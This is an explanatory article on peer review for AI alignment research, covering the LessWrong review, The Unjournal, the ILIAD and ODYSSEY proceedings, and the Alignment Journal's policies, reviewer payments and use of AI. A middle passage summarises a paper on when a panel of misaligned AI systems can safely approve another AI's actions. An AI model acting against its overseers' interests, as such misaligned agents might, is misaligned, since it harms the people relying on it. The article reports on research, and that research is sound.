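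LessWrong had more success with an annual review in which users nominate, review and vote on posts from an earlier year. In *Review AI Alignment posts*, one of the site's developers encouraged alignment researchers to use the review as a test bed. The developer had hesitated to create anything more official because the field had so few shared standards of quality. Users had nominated 88 alignment posts from 2021.

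Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who had written a newsletter summarising the field's papers, doubted that reviewers would catch many mistakes, because they would have to reason better than the authors. Shah predicted that they would repeat old disagreements about whether the work was worth doing instead of examining its details. Another commenter pointed out that reviewers only need to make different mistakes from the author, not fewer. Shah agreed but still didn't expect them to catch much. Shah already gave authors private feedback, and estimated that making it public would take perhaps ten times as much work, because people with very different backgrounds would have to understand it.

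The results were better than Shah's prediction would suggest, at least for the best reviews. *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* reported $4,425 in prizes so far. Reviews that showed some effort typically earned $50 to $100, and the largest prize was $200. The blogger nostalgebraist wrote a new review of Kokotajlo's post, praising its central question but complaining that the examples listed how much computing power would be used, not what it would produce. The organiser wrote that this review made the post's main point clear for the first time. The organiser was also considering $400 to $1,000 for the earlier review by Shimi's team. These reviews were the organiser's favourites, so they don't tell us much about the average review.

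The annual review gives readers a ranking and some useful commentary. But it comes too late to help authors improve their work, and one of its defenders thought detailed reviews were probably more useful soon after publication. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the voters are experts.

One commenter opposed a separate journal because it would split researchers' attention, and wanted to turn the Alignment Forum into something like a journal, with structured reviews, paid reviewers and a front page that ranked posts by ratings and citations instead of upvotes. The commenter based the idea on a proposal by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which people or groups review papers and readers subscribe to the reviewers they trust. Another commenter had worked on a similar change to OpenReview, a website that conferences use for peer review, and said the design had grown too complicated for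 the engineering effort available.

### Reviews without a journal's verdict

The biology journal eLife reviews preprints publicly and, according to the reader who suggested it as a model in 2021, selects the best-reviewed ones for publication. An alignment version could do the same for forum posts. Selection still gives authors a certificate, but the certificate is only valuable if people respect whoever makes the selection, which in eLife's case is an established journal.

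The Unjournal, founded by David Reinstein, goes further and doesn't publish papers at all. It pays experts to evaluate and rate research that is already online, and publishes their evaluations. It doesn't accept or reject papers, so authors can still submit them to a journal. It started with economics, policy and social science, and its most relevant evaluations have covered work on topics such as expert opinion on AI safety practices, forecasts of existential risk and the effect of AI on economic growth.

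The Unjournal's *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026), a discussion paper for its team, says that the organisation still had no clear strategy for AI safety and governance after following the area for more than a year. The team was considering more technical safety research but didn't want to duplicate the Alignment Journal. It was also unsure whether to evaluate an October 2025 post by the philosopher Toby Ord, who had used published charts to argue that one stage of training AI models uses computing power very inefficiently. Six months later, nobody had independently checked Ord's chain of calculations, and newer research had changed the available evidence. The team thought it had missed the chance for a rapid response.

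Reviewing can be slow even without journal issues, deadlines or acceptance decisions, because someone still has to choose the work and find the right experts. A careful reader can learn much more from an Unjournal evaluation than from a journal's name. But a hiring committee that doesn't know the Unjournal would have to read the evaluation and decide whether to trust it, which takes more effort than recognising NeurIPS on a CV.

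## The journals and proceedings that were launched

Kristen Carlson, Allison Duettmann, Steve Omohundro and Roman Yampolskiy, who have all written about the risks of advanced AI, founded *SuperIntelligence*, a journal on AI safety and alignment. It publishes articles, reports, commentary, letters and reviews of books, films and podcasts. Peer review is optional under its rules for authors, *Submissions*, and authors can decline it by ticking a box, so readers can't assume that experts have checked an article. The editors allow up to 30% of a submission to be unedited AI text, as long as every author has read every word and somebody has checked that the sources exist.

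### The ILIAD proceedings

The Alignment Journal grew out of ILIAD, a conference series on mathematical and conceptual alignment research. About 120 people attended the first conference in Berkeley in 2024. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel, 2025) reports that the organisers then took more than eight months to publish nine workshop papers. They had randomly assigned each submitting author two papers to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. They also found it hard to apply a consistent standard. Their main worry had been getting too few submissions, but they received enough and thought the quality was good.

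The organisers of the second conference, ODYSSEY, in August 2025, aimed to finish within two months and offered to pay reviewers. A useful review earned $200 and an excellent one $400. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn another $100 by turning the discussion into a review summary, which the organisers then called a "reviewer abstract". A paper cost about $850, based on an average of 2.5 reviews at about $300 each, plus the summary.

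The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to reply to authors after the conference. The organisers wondered whether to tie payment to the whole conversation. They also recognised that the conference deadline might explain the prompt reports, and they had no unpaid group for comparison. When the founders of the Alignment Journal described the trial in April 2026, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked what they thought of the payments.

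ODYSSEY is also an imperfect guide to whether authors will submit to the Alignment Journal. Its proceedings, unlike the journal, were not archival, so authors risked less by submitting.

The review summaries are easier to judge, because the founders published three of them next to the papers' abstracts. One is for *A Model for Scaling Laws of General Intelligence*, a mathematical account of why larger AI models perform better. According to the abstract, general abilities emerge abruptly once a model reaches a certain size. The reviewer, Rif A. Saurous, explained this result. The imagined AI model has a fixed capacity, which can be divided between circuits that each help with one task and circuits that use more capacity but help with every task. Below a certain size, all the capacity goes to single-task circuits, and above it a large share suddenly goes to general ones.

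Saurous then warned that nothing in this model is actually "learned", since it describes the best way to divide capacity and leaves out the training process and the supply of data. Saurous thought one of the results was more of a sanity check than a surprise. The paper also didn't explain why so many general circuits appear at the threshold, and it was unclear how far anyone should believe the model. The paper's own abstract leaves out most of these points.

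The organisers had asked for summaries of 150 to 500 words and told reviewers to describe specific weaknesses instead of just calling something weak. They had worried that authors and reviewers would fight over the wording, but there was very little conflict. The three published summaries may be better than average, since the founders picked them to show what a summary can do.

### From preprint to review summary

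The Alignment Journal's founders published tentative plans in April 2026 and firmer policies in September. Some of the plans are now policy, but the rules for the discussion between authors and reviewers come mostly from the April proposal.

The Alignment Journal's September policy requires authors to start by posting a preprint on arXiv or one of four other academic servers. In April, the founders had only encouraged preprints. The editors make exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate server doesn't accept. A post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum doesn't count as a preprint, although one reader of the 2021 proposal had wanted it to. Forum writers therefore have to turn a post into a paper before submitting it, but the paper can be in any format.

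An editor then checks whether the paper is worth sending to reviewers, and declines it if it clearly fails the journal's criteria. In April the founders had not settled the rules for this desk check, but they have since published a list of common reasons for rejection.

If the paper passes, it appears on the journal's homepage, where researchers can nominate themselves to review it, so anyone who sees a paper listed but never published can infer that the editors rejected it or the authors withdrew it. The founders admitted that this might deter some authors, especially those from fields without public review. The feedback they received was more positive than negative, and they pointed out that several successful machine learning conferences already make rejections public.

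A senior editor can handle a paper but usually recruits an "action editor" to lead the review. The April plan lets authors suggest reviewers, but the editor would typically invite at most one of them. The founders were getting promising results from language models that suggest reviewers. People who volunteer to review a paper have to show relevant expertise like any other reviewer, but they may still have a personal interest in it. The founders thought this bias was probably smaller than that of reviewers suggested by authors.

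Under the April plan, the discussion works like a private internet forum. Reviewers can ask a question before writing a full report, so they don't waste pages on a misunderstanding. Authors and reviewers can reply to each other without waiting for an editor to approve each step, and the editor ends the discussion when it stops being useful. Reviewers may later publish their own comments, but not the authors' replies.

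If the editors accept the paper, they ask one reviewer to write the summary. Some people had suggested an editor should do it, since an editor might be more neutral and a reviewer might just repeat their first report. The founders preferred to choose whoever had done the best reviewing, and they didn't want to give unpaid editors more work.

Authors don't have to agree with the summary. If they can't persuade the reviewer or editors to change it, they can withdraw the paper, and neither is published. The founders expect editors to work hard to find a compromise first. That gives authors some power to soften criticism, particularly if the editors want to publish the paper. But under the September policy, a summary should warn readers when authors haven't shared the code or data needed to reproduce their results.

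### Paying reviewers

In April the founders expected to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. Their draft formula started with $100 plus $20 for each page, not counting appendices. An excellent review would double this base pay. Reviewers would also earn $100 for each week they finished before the four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the summary. For a 20-page paper, this works out as follows:

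| Part of the payment | Standard review, one week early | Excellent review, two weeks early, with summary |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay: $100 + (20 × $20) | $500 | $500 |
| Doubling for excellence | $0 | $500 |
| Speed bonus | $100 | $200 |
| Summary | $0 | $300 |
| **Total** | **$600** | **$1,500** |

On these terms, two standard reviews and one excellent one for a paper would cost $2,700. That is close to the $3,000 average the founders considered reasonable, and more than three times what an ODYSSEY paper cost. By October the Alignment Journal promised on its homepage to pay reviewers, with a bonus for being early, but it didn't list any rates.

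Paying by the page gives editors on a budget a reason to prefer short papers. The founders were comfortable with this because long papers really do take more work to review, and editors who rely on free labour may waste it on long papers with small results. They worried more about some other problems:

- Reviewers might dispute an editor's judgement of their work, or suspect that favourable reviews earn more.
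- Editors might pay their friends too generously.
- Other academics might see the scheme as a way for researchers to pocket charitable money.
- Some reviewers can't accept payment, including many government researchers and foreign students on education visas.

For reviewers who can't take the money, the founders offered to donate it to a nonprofit the reviewer chooses, though they admitted this is a much weaker incentive. They said that if the payments did harm, they would change or drop them.

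The quality bonus looks like the riskiest part to me. Anyone can check a page count or a date, but somebody has to decide which reviews are excellent, and in a small field the editor will often know the reviewer. The founders considered letting the other reviewers divide a shared pot. That would reduce the editor's power, but reviewers might reward people who agreed with them.

### What the journal will publish

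The journal's three acceptance criteria are correctness, insight and value to current alignment researchers. For correctness, authors have to state serious caveats prominently, in the abstract if necessary. A paper doesn't have to be new in the strict academic sense, so a good synthesis can qualify. But the editors don't think it's enough that a paper might be useful someday, and they would send such papers to arXiv or to a journal that only checks correctness.

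The editors want each paper to make a claim that would still matter if any particular AI model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. This could be a theorem, a formal framework or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". They also want more negative results, such as impossibility proofs and refutations of published papers.

*Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents*, one of the first papers under review, is a good example. Its authors ask when a panel of AI systems can safely approve another AI's actions, even if none of the panel is fully aligned. Each member reports whether a proposed action would serve its own goals better than a baseline policy that a human has chosen. Suppose an action can go ahead with up to *k* objections. The authors prove that this rule is safe exactly when, whichever *k* members one removes, the human's utility (a numerical measure of how good an outcome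 is for the human) has the form:

human's utility = weighted sum of the remaining members' utilities + remainder

The weights can't be negative, and neither can the remainder for any feasible action. Once the objectors are removed, everyone left expects to gain from the action, so the human can't expect to lose from it. This result doesn't depend on which AI models are on the panel.

The editors decline interpretability papers that report findings about a model's internals without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. They also decline new training methods promoted mainly for their performance, studies of attacks and defences that don't engage with theory, and surveys without deep synthesis. They are currently unlikely to review work on human-AI interaction, cognitive science, AI governance or computer security. They welcome rigorous experiments on misalignment in the most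 advanced AI systems, but a study that only measures how often a model misbehaves probably won't qualify, because the editors reject such evaluations unless they also advance theory.

One reader of the original announcement objected to the journal's name because they understood "alignment" as the specific task of matching an AI's values to human values. They thought "theoretical AI safety" described the scope better. Some researchers, for example, study AI systems that would be safe for reasons other than having the right values. The founders had already called the label "broad and often contested" in *An Alignment Journal* and left later changes of scope to the editorial board.

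The reader has a point. Another paper under review, *General Agents Contain World Models*, extends a proof that sufficiently capable agents must contain a model of their surroundings, which an observer could roughly reconstruct by questioning them. The result may well help people align AI systems, but it isn't about values. The mismatch between the journal's name and scope seems fairly harmless as long as authors read the scope before submitting. It could more easily mislead outsiders, who may expect an alignment journal to cover the whole field.

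Riedel worried that very speculative philosophy would make the journal look soft, and told a reader who had asked about philosophy that the journal could review a field well only if it had a good editor for that field. Riedel thought separate sections for mathematics, experiments and philosophy might help, but would be hard to get right so early. Riedel invited readers to make the case for philosophy by listing papers that would belong in the journal.

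By September the editors were welcoming moral philosophy and decision theory, and the senior board included a philosopher, Seth Lazar. The editors were still declining agenda and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. Precise philosophical arguments therefore have a good chance of acceptance, but the speculative work the reader had in mind will probably stay on forums.

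### Editors, advisers and funders

Eight senior editors have authority over all scholarly decisions and can appoint and remove senior editors. The full board hears appeals. Until it adopts a formal system of governance, it also decides by consensus on scope, acceptances and new editors. Consensus protects authors from a single editor's preferences, but if all eight have to agree on every acceptance, decisions could be slower than the journal intends.

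The managing editors, MacKinlay and Riedel, run operations and strategy. They can propose editorial policies but defer to the board on scholarly matters. Seven advisers, including Paul Christiano, Scott Aaronson and Victoria Krakovna, can see everything the editors do but don't normally handle papers. An adviser may agree to act as an ombudsman and hear complaints against the senior or managing editors.

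The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the journal's first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave additional money, and NTT Research, where Riedel works, provided in-kind support. The nonprofit Principles of Intelligence is the journal's legal home for now, and the founders expect to set up an independent nonprofit later.

A reader asked what would happen if AI companies offered the journal money to make tests of AI capabilities more prestigious to publish. Riedel thought the money wouldn't be worth the risk of bias. At the very least, the journal would need a disclosure on every paper by a funder's employee, and rules to keep editors and reviewers with conflicts of interest away from those papers. Riedel would consider personal donations from current or former employees, but hoped for a broad range of funders like arXiv's. Riedel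 expected many funders to be interested if the journal earned respect, so it should never have to depend on a company.

Refusing the companies' money doesn't remove their influence entirely. Senior editor Benjamin Van Roy leads a team at Google DeepMind, where Krakovna also works, and another adviser, Jacob Tsimerman, works at OpenAI. It would be hard to recruit a strong board in this field without people from AI companies. The journal needs conflict-of-interest rules whoever funds it, and in April the founders still listed them as undecided.

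### AI in the review process

The founders of the Alignment Journal plan to allow language models freely. ICML's 2026 policy was stricter, asking authors and reviewers to choose between using no AI and using it only to understand and polish text. The founders based their tentative policy on The Unjournal's, which requires people to disclose their use of AI. They thought this extra openness was justified while norms are changing so quickly.

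Some evidence suggests that AI reviews are useful. At the AAAI conference in 2026, the organisers gave each of 22,977 submissions one clearly labelled AI review, with no score or recommendation. The reviews cost less than $1 per paper. People who answered a survey rated them above human reviews on six of nine measures of quality, especially for spotting technical errors. But 49.4% of reviewers said the AI missed things a human would catch, and only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation. The AI was weakest at judging whether a paper was new and important, which is the kind of judgement the journal's value criterion requires. Today's models would probably do better, since the trial used older ones.

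The ICLR study tested a more modest use of AI, in which a language model privately suggested improvements to more than 20,000 reviews. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% made changes. Evaluators who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised review 89% of the time. The Alignment Journal's founders want to try something similar, with an editor checking the suggestions first.

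The founders' immediate priority is a desk-check tool that finds errors an editor can easily verify. If it proves accurate, the journal might automatically return flagged papers to their authors for correction. The founders may also buy specialised AI reports for about $30 each, but reviewers would only see these after submitting their own, so that the AI doesn't shape their first impression. The founders don't plan to reject papers just because AI wrote the text. For now, they treat obvious AI writing as a reason to look at a paper more closely, because it tends to go with low quality.

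### The first papers

On 22 October, when MacKinlay and colleagues opened submissions to everyone, the homepage listed four papers under review, which probably came from authors whom the editors had invited since September:

| Paper | Subject | Reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| *Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents* | Approval of an AI's actions by a panel of imperfect AIs | 0 of 2 |
| *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* | When training on an imperfect stand-in for human values leads to catastrophe | 0 of 2 |
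| *General Agents Contain World Models* | Whether capable agents must have a model of their surroundings | 1 of 2 |
| *Superalignment Anti-Literature Review* | The limits of proposed methods for controlling superintelligent AI | 2 of 3 |

The editors had therefore filled three of nine reviewer places. The two papers without reviewers are both quite mathematical, which may make suitable reviewers harder to find, but four papers are too few to show a pattern. The list also leaves out papers the editors declined at the desk check, so it doesn't show how many they had received.

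As of early December, the journal does not appear to have announced an acceptance or published turnaround times. It had been open to everyone for only about six weeks, and a four-week review followed by revisions would take up most of that time. Riedel hopes eventually to publish papers about a month after submission, but did not expect the first ones to move that fast.

The founders have promised to publish turnaround times, reviewers' workloads and authors' satisfaction. They said they would continue only if the community's feedback was positive and the board still believed the journal was achieving something that wouldn't happen without it. If they close it, the accepted papers will stay online.
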